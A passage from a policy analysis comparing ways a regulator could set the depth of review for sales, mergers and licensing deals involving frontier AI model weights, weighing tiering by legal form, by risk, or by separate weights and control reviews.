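If the authority instead cared most about who controls AI developers and gave change of control top priority, the merger would rank first, followed by the licence with hiring, the start-up sale and the bank sale. Which ranks higher, the start-up sale or the merger, therefore depends on whether the authority worries more about theft and misuse or about power over developers.

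The start-up sale ranks as riskier than the bank sale however the authority weighs the four factors, because it is riskier in capability and security and equal in the other two. Both are sales of a copy, so legal form can't distinguish them, which is the clearest reason not to rely on form alone.

The merger still deserves attention because it would put two of the few frontier laboratories under one board and could create a danger that neither had by itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models, a very capable one that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker one that has it, and warn that using them together could create serious risks. A company that already had one of these models could create the same risk by buying the weights of the other. A reviewer of an asset sale should therefore ask what other models the buyer holds.

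If the authority checked only the recipient in the licence with hiring, it would miss a weakness at the seller. Birch guards its copy well, but the 20 people left at Alder now have to protect a frontier model that 100 people used to look after. The authority should also examine any seller that keeps a copy and loses much of its staff.

### Three rules for setting the depth of review

An authority could base the depth of review on the deal's legal form, or on its risk, with legal form as one factor. It could also review the transfer of the weights and the change in control of the company separately.

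| Rule | Bank sale | Start-up sale | Laboratory merger | Licence with hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier by legal form | Light | Light | Full | Light, unless hiring counts |
| Tier by risk, with form as one factor | Light | Full | Intermediate or full | Full |
| Separate reviews | Weights: light | Weights: full | Control: full | Weights: full; control: full if hiring counts |

Tiering by legal form is the easiest to run. Alder's lawyers can read the contract and know which procedure applies, and nobody has to test the model first. But the start-up would get frontier weights after the same quick check as the bank, and companies could save time by splitting a takeover into parts. Officials would also have to fully review the purchase of a small developer whose only models were out of date.

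Tiering by risk would separate the two sales correctly, but somebody has to measure the risk before the review can begin. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses technical inputs, measured capability and deployment context as possible elements of a definition, each with its own disadvantages. Training computation is the easiest input to check but a poor guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding even though they think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

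Numerical thresholds also need regular updating, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warns, and developers can manipulate the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects to accounting rules that let developers omit repeated computations and abandoned branches of development. A seller near the threshold could use such omissions to move its model into the lighter tier.

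Testing the model's capabilities directly avoids that problem but creates another. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if rules apply only once somebody finds a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for one. Alder might qualify for a quick sale because it had never tested whether its model could attack a power network. The authority could remove that advantage by giving every untested model a full review and having its own evaluators repeat the most important tests. These steps would make the procedure slower and more expensive, and the evaluators could still miss a danger nobody had thought to test for.

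Under separate reviews, officials would examine the weights before another party got a copy, and examine control before anyone took over a company that held frontier weights or hired most of its staff. The pathogen rules already resemble the weights review, and the nuclear rules resemble the control review. Without its own risk tiers, the weights review would take as long for the bank as for the start-up.

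Legislators could decide which companies the control review covers by borrowing from the mixed tests that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider. These tests would cover a developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations or $100 million worth of computing power, and might be combined with a test of its annual spending. A company that bought its weights might meet none of these tests, so a law on transfers would have to cover holders of weights as well as developers.

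The main drawback of this rule is duplication. If Birch bought Alder and wanted to copy the weights to its own servers, it would need both approvals. If each review took 60 days, the two would take 60 days in parallel or 120 in sequence. The authority might also approve the purchase but refuse the copying. That would frustrate Birch, but it could be sensible, because the weights would stay with the people who already guard them.

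Two separate reviews could also miss a danger that comes from combining a model with people who can improve it. Suppose Birch bought a modest model and hired five researchers who knew how to make it much more capable. The officials examining the weights might see little danger, and hiring five people wouldn't trigger a control review. The officials running the two reviews would need to share their files and be able to open a joint review.

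The relative importance of the two reviews would probably change over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that strict rules on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. A review of private sales would be much milder, but it would serve no purpose for a model whose dangerous abilities were already available in models people could download. The control review would remain useful as long as a few companies built the most capable models.
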